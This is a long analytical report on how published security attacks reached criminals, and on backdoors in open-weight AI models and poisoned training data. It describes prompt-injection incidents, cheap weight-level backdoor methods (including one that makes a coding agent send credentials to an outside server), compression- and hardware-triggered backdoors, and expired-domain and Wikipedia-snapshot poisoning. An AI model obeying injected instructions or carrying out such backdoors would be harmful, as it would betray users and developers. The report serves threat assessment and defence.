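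In 2012 someone altered Juniper's code, and the company did not announce the discovery until December 2015. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016) found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that changing one of Dual_EC's constants allowed an eavesdropper to decrypt the private connections. Dual_EC was already suspected of containing a backdoor, and the change in effect gave the intruder control of it. Nobody has publicly proved who did it, but the change was useful only to someone able to monitor the traffic, which suggests an intelligence service.

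Of these cases, Juniper's is the most similar to a weight-level backdoor. The attacker replaced a few numbers, the firewalls kept working normally, and the company did not announce the problem until about three years later.

### Attacks that criminals could copy or buy

In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a malicious compiler, the program that turns source code into software that runs. It would add a backdoor to the login program and add the same trick to every new copy of itself. Someone who read the source code of either program would find nothing wrong.

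The best-known malicious attack similar to Thompson's is XcodeGhost, from 2015. It was an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, that circulated on Chinese file-sharing sites. Many developers had gone to those sites because Apple's official download was slow in China, and those who used the altered copy unknowingly put malicious code into their own iPhone apps. XcodeGhost was cruder than Thompson's design because it did not hide itself in future compilers. Induc, a virus found in 2009, came closer by spreading through the Delphi compiler, and using it as the endpoint would reduce the lag to 25 years. In both cases, attackers used only the easy part of the idea, as the uploaders of the altered templates did.

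BadUSB also went from research to criminal use. In 2014, Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell showed that they could reprogram an ordinary USB drive to act as a keyboard and type commands into any computer it was plugged into. In March 2020, the FBI issued its first alert about criminals mailing such devices. According to The Record, a security news site, the alert came after the security firm Trustwave discovered one at an American hospitality company. The criminals were FIN7, a gang known for phishing emails. UCLA's *The FIN7 Cyber Actors Targeting US Businesses through USB Keystroke Injection Attacks*, which reproduces the alert, describes packages with teddy bears or gift cards, addressed to staff in human resources, IT and management.

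FIN7 used a device already on the market, so it did not have to reprogram anything. A later FBI alert notes that such devices are commonly available online. The gang returned in 2021 with fake thank-you letters from Amazon, and The Record reports that in cases the FBI investigated, the gang went on to install ransomware.

Attackers adopted dependency confusion the fastest because it required almost no work. Many companies build software from both public and private packages. Willison (2021), summarizing Alex Birsan's original disclosure, explains that someone who uploads a public package with the same name as a company's private one can often get the company's computers to run it, because some installers check both sources and choose the higher version number. Birsan tested this on more than 35 technology companies and collected over $130,000 in rewards.

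Sonatype (2021), which sells tools for detecting such packages, counted over 275 imitations within 48 hours of the news. PortSwigger's *Open source software repositories play 'whack-a-mole' as 'dependency confusion' supply chain attacks* reports that the total passed 5,000 in less than a month. Sonatype's headline called the first 275 packages malicious, but its article described them as imitations of Birsan's proof of concept. Most of the copying was not criminal, and many people were hoping to collect rewards of their own. But Sonatype's *PyPI and npm Flooded With Over 5,000 Dependency Confusion Copycats* also describes packages that went well beyond a harmless test and stole system files, including a file that holds password data.

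### Indirect prompt injection spread slowly

In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described how a web page, email or document could contain instructions for an AI model that reads it. They called this indirect prompt injection. The first uses outside research were mostly petty. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists "hire me" messages hidden in CVs and requests for favourable reviews hidden in academic papers.

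Unit 42 reported its first clearly malicious example in December 2025. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments also contained hidden instructions for any AI ad checker to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a real ad checker.

An attack on the coding assistant Cline in February 2026 did reach users. Cline used an AI model to sort incoming bug reports, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says an unknown person reportedly used prompt injection to help steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software. The intruder then released an unauthorised version that installed OpenClaw, an AI agent, without the users' consent. Cline said OpenClaw was not malicious and revoked the credentials that day. The general technique had taken three years to lead to an attack like this, but *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an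 Agent*, an investigation of the incident, found that the attacker had spotted a security researcher's test code for this specific exploit before the researcher announced it.

Web surveys better show how common the technique has become. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. Many were defensive. In the full collection, which included two other sources, roughly 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 to identify AI visitors, compared with 1,500 meant to manipulate someone's reputation. When the researchers tested such pages on 13 models, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when the page kept its original structure.

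Google ran a similar search and reported in April 2026 that attackers had not "productionized this research at scale". It found few attempts to steal data and little use of the more advanced published methods, although malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google attributes the delay to two obstacles. The attacks used to be difficult, and a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. Google expected both obstacles to shrink, and later reports fit that expectation. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found sites trying to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing their own tools for these attacks.

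### Spectre, Rowhammer and printed patches

Spectre and Meltdown, published in January 2018, affected processors in billions of devices. A modern processor saves time by starting work before determining whether it is needed. If the work isn't needed, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its fast memory. Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on shared servers, describes how an attacker can time memory reads to recover another program's secrets one bit at a time.

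Within weeks of the disclosure of Meltdown and Spectre, the testing organisation AV-Test found almost 140 files related to the flaws, and some reports raised a false alarm by calling them malware. Grooten (2018), in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre*, pointed out that AV-Test itself believed most of the files were proofs of concept.

Criminals later had access to a much better Spectre exploit. The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* describes a working version that surfaced in 2021 and could read a Linux computer's password file. It appears to have come from CANVAS, a commercial tool for authorised attacks, whose maker had offered customers a Spectre exploit since February 2018. Pirated copies of CANVAS had been circulating since at least October 2020. The Record found no evidence that anyone had used the exploit in a real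 attack.

Researchers have continued to find new variants. At WHY2025, a Dutch hacker camp, a team showed it could steal a web server's private key from another customer's virtual machine at a real public cloud provider, and Google paid the team $151,515. In September 2026, Kovacs (2026) reported another attack, from the research group VUSec, in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*. Underhill (2026), in *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes*, says it can leak the scrambled form of a Linux administrator's password in minutes. None of this is evidence of criminal use. After researchers demonstrated a Spectre attack on Cloudflare's servers, the company said it had found no signs of exploitation over the previous three years, The Hacker News reported in August 2026.

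The lack of sightings is weaker evidence of non-use here than it would be for ordinary malware. The discoverers' site, *Meltdown and Spectre*, says users probably could not detect an attack, because it leaves no traces in traditional log files. If a government had used Spectre carefully against a few targets, it might well have gone unnoticed.

Rowhammer, an attack published in 2014, reads the same parts of a memory chip so rapidly that nearby bits flip from 0 to 1 or back. *EVAX*, a paper on detecting hardware attacks, notes that such flips can compromise operating systems and browsers. Memory makers have added protections, but researchers have repeatedly bypassed them. Rowhammer has no well-documented criminal use, although an attack could be mistaken for a hardware fault.

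Adversarial patches are printed patterns that make an image-recognition system misidentify what is in front of its camera. Researchers had made them work on physical objects by 2017. They appear in demonstrations and on clothing sold to people who dislike surveillance, but there is no well-known case of a criminal depending on one, and someone who wants to avoid a camera can wear a mask. The closest recorded case is probably the printed hat in Raff and colleagues' collection.

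### What the attacks that crossed had in common

Attackers are more likely to adopt an academic attack if it is easy to carry out, but ease alone does not explain which ones they used. Flame's forgery required some of the best cryptanalysts in the world, and attackers still carried it out. A working Spectre exploit was available in pirated software, but no one is known to have used it.

Whether attackers had an easier method explains more. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, notes that running a Spectre or Meltdown attack locally requires a valid account or a separate break-in. A criminal who has already broken in usually has simpler ways to steal passwords. By contrast, whoever altered Juniper's firewalls gained a way to read encrypted traffic without touching each customer's network, which would be hard to do by phishing. FIN7 is a partial exception.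 It was already phishing but began mailing drives as well, perhaps because the drives got past email filters and reached people who had learned not to click on links.

Reliability also matters, but it matters less when an attacker can easily try again. Rowhammer works differently on different memory chips, and a printed patch can fail when the light or camera angle changes. Prompt injection also fails most of the time, but a scammer who hides an instruction on a web page does no extra work when another agent reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and 1% obey, the scammer has 100 victims. An attacker with one chance to fool one camera can't make up for a low success rate this way.

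### Early patching hides what would have happened

The most important difference to examine is whether defenders acted early, because they may have prevented the attacks that never arrived. Spectre is the obvious example. Recorded Future's *Vendors Rush to Patch Meltdown and Spectre Vulnerabilities* describes how Google acted before the flaws became public, while Amazon and Microsoft quickly issued emergency patches for their clouds. Without this expensive response, attackers might have used Spectre, so its apparent lack of use by 2026 doesn't show that the response was unnecessary.

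Suppose there was a 50% chance that criminals would have attacked unpatched clouds, that the patches had a 90% chance of stopping them if they tried, and that any successful attack would have become known. Nearly nine years without one would then reduce the probability that the threat was real only from 50% to 47%, and more effective patches would reduce it even less.

SecurityWeek reported in 2021 that many devices were probably still unpatched and vulnerable to Spectre, partly because the patches slowed them down and the risk seemed low. If criminals had badly wanted to use Spectre, they should have attacked some of those devices. The lack of reported attacks on them is fair evidence that patching was not the only reason criminals didn't use it. But it is weak evidence about cloud services, where strangers share the same hardware and Spectre is most useful. Defenders patched the most valuable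 targets first, so the devices left unpatched were poor targets to begin with.

MD5 is a better comparison because defenders closed one route of attack and left another open. After researchers demonstrated the attack in 2008, the certificate authority they had used responded within a day, and there is no well-known case of criminals forging a website certificate with an MD5 collision. The known attack came through Windows, which still accepted an MD5-based signature. The comparison is imperfect, though, because web criminals had alternatives. In 2011, an intruder obtained false certificates for Google and other sites by breaking into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, which required no advanced mathematics.

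Prevention is a poor explanation for the lack of known malicious use of adversarial patches, because attackers apparently ignored the technique even where nobody was defending against it. Raff and colleagues advised most companies not to pay for resistant models. The three attacks without known malicious use therefore don't support a single lesson. Early defensive work may have mattered a great deal for Spectre in the cloud, but a company that bought patch-resistant cameras in 2018 probably wasted its money.

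### Why six out of nine is not a rate

Six of these nine techniques reached attackers, but that share doesn't apply to academic attacks in general, because the techniques attackers used are easier to remember. People remember MD5 because of Flame, and Thompson's lecture partly because of later attacks on software suppliers. Thousands of other attack papers have no such association. Six techniques would be 10% of the total if researchers had published 60 comparable ones, but only 0.3% if they had published 2,000. No one has an agreed list of comparable techniques, and the share of individual software flaws that attackers exploit is not a substitute. The cases show that academic techniques can reach attackers and roughly how long that can take, but not how often it happens.

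Attackers may still adopt the techniques that have no known malicious use. Five years after publication, public reports showed no malicious use of four of the six techniques now known to have reached attackers: MD5 collisions, Dual_EC, compiler backdoors and BadUSB. Juniper's Dual_EC code may already have been altered by then, but nobody outside knew. Spectre is nearly nine years old and Rowhammer about 12, so both have gone without known malicious use for longer than most of those six did, though compiler backdoors went longer still.

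The lags seem to be getting shorter, but the newest ones would look short even if nothing had changed. The three techniques that reached attackers most recently, including chat templates, took under a month, 16 months and nearly three years. A technique published in 2023 cannot have an eight-year lag in 2026, and the slow cases from recent years are not on the list yet. There is still good reason to expect shorter lags now that AI agents can write and test attack code.

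### What the pattern predicts for neural-network backdoors

*BadNets* appeared in 2017, so weight-level backdoors have gone nine years without a confirmed attack, longer than five of the six lags in the table. This is mildly reassuring, but publication may be the wrong starting point, because backdoors are most useful to attackers in AI agents, which have become common only recently. Prompt injection existed for nearly three years before clearly malicious uses appeared. Google says this is because AI systems had to become more capable before attacking them was worthwhile.

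Criminals will probably begin using weight-level backdoors once someone else has done the difficult part. FIN7 bought its USB devices, and the dependency-confusion copycats imitated a published example. The equivalent for backdoors would be a tool that adds one to an ordinary model and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Even then, many criminals would prefer a password stealer as long as it still worked. The first backdoored models to appear would also be hard to interpret, because many would be tests by researchers and curious users, as many early Spectre files and dependency-confusion packages were.

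A government might use an AI backdoor sooner and in secret, and the public could learn of it years later or never. Flame and the Juniper intrusion suggest that states will attempt a difficult attack when it gets them something they can't easily get another way. Both attacks abused channels that customers trusted, so a state might prefer to alter a respected supplier's model rather than upload its own under an unknown name.

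AI backdoors differ most from older attacks in how defenders can detect and repair them. Stevens had software that could recognise a forged MD5 signature from a single example, and Juniper's investigators could compare altered code with earlier versions. There is no equally dependable test for a backdoor in an unfamiliar model. Defenders also cannot fix all backdoored models with one update, as they can a flaw in Windows, because they must deal with each model separately. The closest substitute for an early patch is to restrict what an agent can do, as Microsoft advises.

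## Backdoors in modified models offered for download

In 2026, several people planted backdoors in open-weight models for less than $100 each, and in one set of experiments AI agents did most of the work. Cost therefore probably isn't what keeps criminals from uploading models with backdoors in their weights. What happens after the upload matters more, because criminals gain nothing until someone downloads the model and uses it in a way that lets the backdoor do damage.

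### How an attacker could make one

Attackers usually add a backdoor by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a finished model. They mix ordinary examples with a few that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. This takes far less work than training a model from scratch, because the model already has the skill the attacker wants to misuse. For example, a model that already runs commands for a programmer only has to learn to run a different command when the trigger appears.

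An attacker can also change the weights directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did this to trained image classifiers in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), without poisoning any training data. Their method required close study of each network, but software now does more of that work. Microsoft's Lazarus calculates the edit from a few example sessions, and the security firm Synacktiv has presented a tool for planting backdoors through small weight edits, intended for language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

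The attacker can instead train a small adapter and leave the original weights unchanged. Adapters are easy to make and share, but *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a defender can inspect or remove a separate adapter. An attacker can avoid this by merging the adapter into the model before uploading it, as honest uploaders often do.

### What the 2026 experiments cost

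ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October, describes a complete attack on a coding agent. The firm, which sells security testing, trained a small adapter for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and merged it into the weights. When the trigger appeared, the model made OpenAI's Codex agent send a project's credentials to an outside server. The training set had 500 ordinary examples and 125 poisoned ones. Training took about two and a half hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $8, out of a total of less than $50.

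In separate tests, the model issued the planted command in all 50 requests with the trigger and handled all 50 ordinary requests correctly. With a sample of that size, the true success rate could be as low as about 94%, which would still be high enough for an attacker. In ProjectDiscovery's earlier experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 were enough for success rates of 75% to 98% across three training runs. The Codex attack needed a larger share of poisoned examples because the model had to handle a long set of instructions and eleven tools instead of two.

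ProjectDiscovery used Codex's real instructions and tools in the training examples, so the result does not show that the model would work in a different agent. That is an obstacle for someone who uploads a model for strangers, who may run it in other agents. One of Microsoft's Lazarus models did much worse in an unfamiliar agent format.

*This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, July 2026) reports that a security researcher poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. ThreatCluster, a news aggregator, reports that she used ten training examples. The same month, AISLE described the five models whose backdoor responded to work on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux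 operating system. One person made all five with a single graphics processor, training each for between 14 minutes and a few hours. The planted code appeared in every kernel edit tested.

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) inserted backdoors without training the models. They had AI agents, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2, edit the weights of five vision-language models, which take both images and text. The agents also designed the trigger, a pattern too faint for a person to notice in a picture. Three of the models screen images for banned content, and the backdoor made them rate a harmful image as safe. The other two answer questions about documents, and the backdoor made them give an answer the researchers had chosen.

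Seven of the eight runs finished, and Anthropic's safety filters stopped the other. The agents changed at most 0.023% of a model's weights, and accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most two percentage points. The backdoor worked on 93% to 100% of images in the screening tests and on 78% to 100% in the document tests. The 78% was on a set of shop receipts, many of them long and narrow. Even when the backdoor failed on those receipts, the model gave a garbled version of the chosen answer and never the correct one.

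Tanveer's study, from November, covers 18 checkpoints (saved versions of models) with between 124 million and 31.3 billion parameters. In its most striking result, changing about 0.0002% of the weights (roughly 5,600 numbers) in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, took 332 seconds. The altered model learned only to print a short marker, and Tanveer checked its ordinary behaviour on just eight prompts. Other models learned to write text in the format of a command request, but Tanveer did not show that an agent would carry out the command. The edits also worked poorly on some models. An attempt on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored almost zero, while three of four follow-up attempts on Gemma-2 produced the target text. The study shows that a very fast edit is possible on some models, a much weaker finding than ProjectDiscovery's working theft.

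| Experiment | Method | Reported cost or time | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProjectDiscovery | Adapter merged into a 7-billion-parameter model | Under $50 in total | Planted command issued in 50 of 50 tests |
| Paxton-Fear | Fine-tuning on ten examples | Under $100, about an hour | A working backdoor |
| AISLE | Extra training of five models | 14 minutes to a few hours each | Planted code in all kernel edits |
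| Dabholkar and colleagues | AI agents editing five models | $9.80 to $29.12 per finished run | 78% to 100% |
| Tanveer | Calculated edit to Phi-2 | 332 seconds | A short marker |

These prices leave out most of the labour. The figures for the AI agents cover only usage fees, not the powerful computer the agents worked on or the time the researchers spent building tools and a scoring system for them. ProjectDiscovery's $50 doesn't include staff time. A criminal copying a published method would need less time than the people who invented it, and could get help from a coding agent, but would still need some skill to work out why a first attempt had failed.

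The prices also leave out distribution. Tanveer compares the 332 seconds with the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux, in which an attacker spent about two years gaining the project's trust before adding a backdoor. Tanveer calls the comparison illustrative, but it is lopsided because the 332 seconds include no time spent getting other people to accept the modified model.

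### Who sets off the backdoor

Ordinary malware only needs a victim to load the file or run a program that comes with it, while a backdoor does harm only if the trigger reaches the model and the model's answer has consequences.

In some attacks, the attacker can deliver the trigger. Someone who wants to post banned pictures could add the faint pattern to them and upload them to a site that uses a backdoored filter. The attacker benefits as soon as the filter passes the pictures, so the model needs no permission to run anything. Getting the site to install the altered filter is harder, since a company that wants Google's ShieldGemma can download it from Google. Dabholkar and colleagues suggest that the attacker could publish the altered filter under a lookalike name, or that an intruder or employee could swap the file inside the company.

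An intruder already inside a company usually has easier things to steal. Swapping the company's model for an altered copy could still help the intruder keep some access after the company changes its passwords and rebuilds its machines, because staff might restore the altered model along with everything else. Comparing the file's fingerprint with the developer's would reveal the swap.

An attacker could also send the trigger to an agent in an email or on a web page. But someone who can do that can try indirect prompt injection instead, which works on models the attacker has never touched. A backdoor is more reliable. Injected web instructions succeeded at most 8% of the time in tests by Khodayari and colleagues, while ProjectDiscovery's model issued the planted command in every test. That reliability matters to an attacker who has one chance at one target, but a scammer who can reach thousands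 of agents with the same web page has little reason to distribute a model first.

The victim can also supply the trigger without knowing it. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg used a request to summarise the day's meetings as the trigger. An everyday trigger like this affects more users than a rare one, but the backdoor stays hidden for less time because more people can see the model misbehave.

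ProjectDiscovery mentions two other possible triggers, a customer's name and a future date. A date would let an attacker collect downloads for months before anything suspicious happened, as long as the software running the model gives it the current date. Mir2k tried something similar in November by altering the chat templates of models that were already online, but people who had downloaded them earlier kept the harmless template. A date trigger in the original weights would have affected them too.

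The model also needs access to something valuable. A coding agent that can run commands gives it that access, and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes how a poisoned checkpoint can lead such an agent to run an attacker's code. A person who uses the same checkpoint to write stories faces little risk from it. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor contained only a web address, so the attacker could change what the agent downloaded long after releasing the model. A company that restricts which sites its agents can contact would block this attack.

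### Why abliterated models make good carriers

An attacker needs to give people a reason to download an unofficial copy of a model. Abliteration provides one, because the modified copy answers requests that the official release refuses. ProjectDiscovery considers it the most popular reason that people download modified weights without checking them. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, some with millions of downloads. Individuals uploaded most of them, so one more from an unknown account would not look odd.

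Modified models also appeal to attackers because their weights are supposed to differ from the original's. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested that one could see what a backdoor does by subtracting a good copy of the weights from the backdoored ones. With an abliterated model, the difference would mix the backdoor with the changes that removed refusals.

In simple cases, a defender may be able to separate a backdoor from the intended modification. Abliteration finds the direction in a model's internal calculations that corresponds to refusing and removes it from the weights. A defender could abliterate the official release and compare the result with the uploaded copy to see what differences remain. But uploaders use different methods, and some train the model further afterwards, so an innocent copy could also differ a lot.

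The same problem affects a promising test by Dabholkar and colleagues, in which an AI agent inspected the weights of their models without running them or seeing the originals. The agent flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones, but its task was to decide whether someone had edited the model, and every abliterated model has been edited. The agent also noticed more specific clues, such as altered weights that pushed the answer towards "Safe", so a test that focused on those might still help. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models correctly, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models suspicious.

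Users also cannot reliably disable a backdoor that a model might contain. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing each model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it ran. A direction chosen without knowing the trigger worked no better than a random one. Using the trigger to choose the direction worked better, but a user would not know the trigger.

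Many people who want these models are poor targets for a corporate spy. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes people who made pornography and a cybercrime forum where a user wanted help with scam calls. Such users may have passwords and cryptocurrency worth stealing, and someone planning a scam is unlikely to report the theft. But Harabor and colleagues note that some people use abliterated models for AI safety research and red-teaming. Those users may work on machines that hold an employer's credentials. The three timdedid models ThreatRoundup lists all had "cyber" and "uncensored" in their names, which suggests the uploader wanted to attract people interested in hacking or security.

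The November uploads show that this bait attracts downloads. Mir2k's "abliterated" model had 1,488 downloads in five days, more than three times as many as the "uncensored" one. Both carried ordinary malware, so they are evidence of how people choose models, not of weight-level backdoors.

A company that needs a model without refusals can avoid relying on an unknown uploader by starting from the official release and removing the refusals itself, a process called abliteration. Another commenter on Schneier's post described the choice as learning to do your own abliteration or taking a chance on someone else's. Doing it yourself takes some work, but less than trying to prove that a stranger's copy is clean.

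### Backdoors that compression or hardware activates

People often run copies of models compressed by quantization, which stores each weight with less precision. This can accidentally break a backdoor. When Dabholkar and colleagues quantized six of their altered models, the backdoor still worked as planned in two of them at 4-bit precision and in only one at 8-bit precision.

They conclude that compression either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model, but one of their image-screening models lost its backdoor at 4-bit precision and still agreed with the unaltered version on 98% of ordinary inputs. In most of the other cases where the backdoor failed, the model also stopped working properly on ordinary images, which would make users delete it. An attacker who uploads an already compressed file can avoid both problems by testing it first.

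*Mind the Gap*, which Egashira and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, describes a backdoor that activates when the model is compressed. Compression rounds the model's weights, and many slightly different weights round to the same value. An attacker can therefore build a model that behaves normally at full precision and maliciously after rounding. The paper demonstrates this on three language models with nine types of GGUF compression.

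An attacker could upload the harmless-looking version and let an honest volunteer compress and republish it. The malicious file would then come from an account with a good reputation, and a host that had tested only the original would have found nothing. This is a real advantage for the attacker because third parties publish many of the compressed copies on Hugging Face. But unless the attacker adds a further trigger, the bad behaviour needs none after compression, so anyone who tests the compressed copy has a good chance of seeing it.

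CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a backdoor that depends on the hardware running the model. The security firm sent the same greeting through Codex to two machines running a model from identical files. On a Mac, the Calculator program opened. On an NVIDIA A100, a processor common in data centres, the model only replied politely. The two machines handle very small numbers differently. In one test, the Mac returned zero for all 4,096 products that the A100 calculated correctly. CertiK trained the model so that a difference of this kind determined whether it asked to run a command.

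A reviewer could test this model in a data centre and approve it for staff to run on their laptops. CertiK recommends auditing a model on the machine where it will run. This stealth leaves the attacker with fewer potential victims, and an update to the software that handles those tiny numbers might disable the backdoor.

BadEngram, which Pillar Security announced in October 2026, puts the backdoor in a memory component added to an open-weight model. A scanner that inspects only the model's main weights could miss it, but the attack can't affect models without that component. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) is based on the company's announcement. Since Pillar sells protection against such attacks, BadEngram's practical importance remains uncertain until someone else tests it.

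The extra stealth helps most criminals little as long as few defenders inspect weights. If an attacker uploads 100 ordinary backdoored models and each has a 1% chance of discovery, 99 survive on average. A perfectly hidden version would save one more. If that version worked only on Macs, and a fifth of the downloaders had Macs, the attacker would lose 80% of the possible victims to save one upload. If hosts instead checked every model with a detector that found half the backdoors, perfect stealth would double the number that survived, and the attacker might accept losing some victims.

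An attacker's choice of technique also depends on how careful the target is. A hardware-dependent backdoor might be worth the effort against a government agency that tests models before use, especially if the attacker knows which machines the agency uses for testing and which it uses to run the model afterward. A simple fine-tuned backdoor is stealthy enough against an ordinary company that does no testing.

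### What else the attacker could upload

An attacker with a convincing model page has several things to put behind it.

| Option | Training needed | What must happen after the download | What could find it | Confirmed malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-borne malware | None | The victim runs the malicious code | A malware scan, in many cases | Yes |
| Altered chat template | None | The model obeys the added text, and an agent or user acts on it | Reading the template | Yes |
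| Backdoored adapter | A short run | The trigger appears and the output does harm | A check of the adapter's weights | No |
| Backdoored whole model | A short run, or none if the attacker edits the weights | The trigger appears and the output does harm | Comparison with the original, or a behavioural test that happens to work | No |

File formats limit some of these options. Düzgün notes that software for the Safetensors format rejects any file with extra data after the weights, which rules out Mir2k's hiding place. A model in that format can still come with a template, but anyone can read the template. A backdoor in the weights passes both the format check and an inspection of the template, because it consists only of weights, which every model file must contain.

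Changing the weights also allows for triggers that are hard to write into a template. A template can check for chosen words, but AISLE's models recognised a subject, so an attacker who wants to sabotage a particular kind of work has a good reason to change the weights.

For theft, the choice depends on how many downloads lead to a success. Let *m* be the share of downloads on which malware works. A backdoor works on a share

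g × t × s,

where *g* is the share of users who let the model run commands, *t* is the share of those whose use includes the trigger, and *s* is how often the backdoor then succeeds. If each theft is worth the same, the backdoor brings in more when g × t × s is greater than *m*.

Suppose 1,000 people download the model, 10% of them connect it to an agent, half of those mention the trigger, and the backdoor succeeds 80% of the time. The backdoor then works on 40 downloads, or 4%. If malware works on 10%, it compromises 100 users, and the criminal should choose malware. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how little the backdoor's price matters. At $50, it adds five cents per download, and even if it were free, it would still compromise 60 fewer users than malware.

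In this example, malware would have to succeed on fewer than 4% of downloads before the backdoor claimed more victims. The backdoor could also come out ahead by staying online longer. If hosts removed the malware after five days and the backdoored model after 50, the malware would claim 100 victims and the backdoor 400 at the same rate of downloads. But a malware uploader can start again under another name. The account that JFrog caught in November was back within five hours. Staying online longer is therefore an advantage only if hosts make it hard for uploaders to return, and the backdoored model may not last 50 days if half of the agent users are setting off the trigger.

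The comparison with altered templates is closer. A template needs the same agent and the same trigger, but it works only if the model follows its instructions. If the model did so 20% of the time, roughly as Qwen3-8B did on AgentDojo, the template in this example would produce 10 victims out of 1,000, compared with 40 for the backdoor. If the backdoor was used in agents it was not trained for and worked only 40% of the time, like one of the Lazarus models, it would still produce 20. On these assumptions, a criminal who has already decided to hijack agents has reason to spend the $50 now.

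Criminals have apparently not switched to weight-level backdoors. They may lack the skill, or they may not have compared the two methods. They could also use a larger model that obeys templates more often, such as GPT-OSS-20B. A packaged tool that handled the training would remove the need for that skill. Routine template checks by hosts would make altered templates less attractive, and Düzgün's scan of the whole site in November showed such checks are practical. Either change could move agent hijackers to weight-level backdoors, even if password thieves kept using malware.

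For an attacker who wants one particular victim, a backdoor in the weights may already be a better choice than malware or a malicious template. A scanner might catch malware aimed at a well-defended company, and a template containing the company's name would look suspicious. A backdoor in the weights can activate only when that name appears, so other users are unaffected. The attacker would still have to get the company to use the model, perhaps by publishing a version trained for a task that few other models do well.

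## Poisoned training data and the stakes for frontier models

The main way for an outsider to plant a backdoor in a frontier model is to get text into its training data. Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the public web. They then turn it into an assistant or agent through post-training, which uses a much smaller set of examples, along with rewards for good results. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting text into the pretraining data, but getting examples into post-training usually takes access to the developer or one of its suppliers.

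### Buying and editing web pages

By 2023, hundreds of papers on data poisoning had assumed that the attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker would do this in practice.

Many large image collections of the time were only lists of web addresses with captions, so everyone who used one had to download the pictures themselves. When a domain name on the list expired, anyone could buy it and put a different picture at the old address. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of images each. The researchers bought six expired domains from each of 10 collections and logged the requests without serving any pictures. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads of these collections they could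 have poisoned.

Poisoning even a tiny share of the training data can be enough to make a model misbehave. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures, about 0.00025% of the total, and it misidentified the picture they had chosen in 60% of their attempts. The attack used no trigger, so it was not a backdoor.

They also found a way to poison text. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site. Wikipedia took these twice a month, going through its articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before its turn, and the snapshot would keep the edit after volunteers removed it from the live page. According to a later paper that cites this work, an attacker might have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way, which would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public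 dataset for pretraining. Vandalising that much of Wikipedia at once would surely attract attention, but a few hundred edits might not.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain trick. In one collection they found a single suspicious domain, whose new owner was using it to show advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, where they examined a few thousand of the roughly four million domains that hosted a changed image. Their search is better evidence than a lack of reports, but it covers only one method and two collections.

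Six of the 10 collections later adopted the defence that the researchers recommended, which is to publish a digital fingerprint of each picture so that users can reject any that have changed. But pictures also change for innocent reasons. By August 2022, about 183 million of the pictures in LAION-400M differed at least slightly from the originals, and a strict check would have rejected them all. Three collections released in 2023 came without fingerprints.

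This evidence is more than three years old and mostly concerns images, so it reveals little about how frontier developers gather text today. It does show that an attacker with very little money could once get material into widely used training data, and that nobody seems to have done so.

### How many documents it takes

Studies of poisoned pretraining used to measure the poison as a share of the training data, typically 0.1%. That made large models look safe because an attacker would have to plant so many documents. A model with 13 billion parameters might be trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), and 0.1% of that is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

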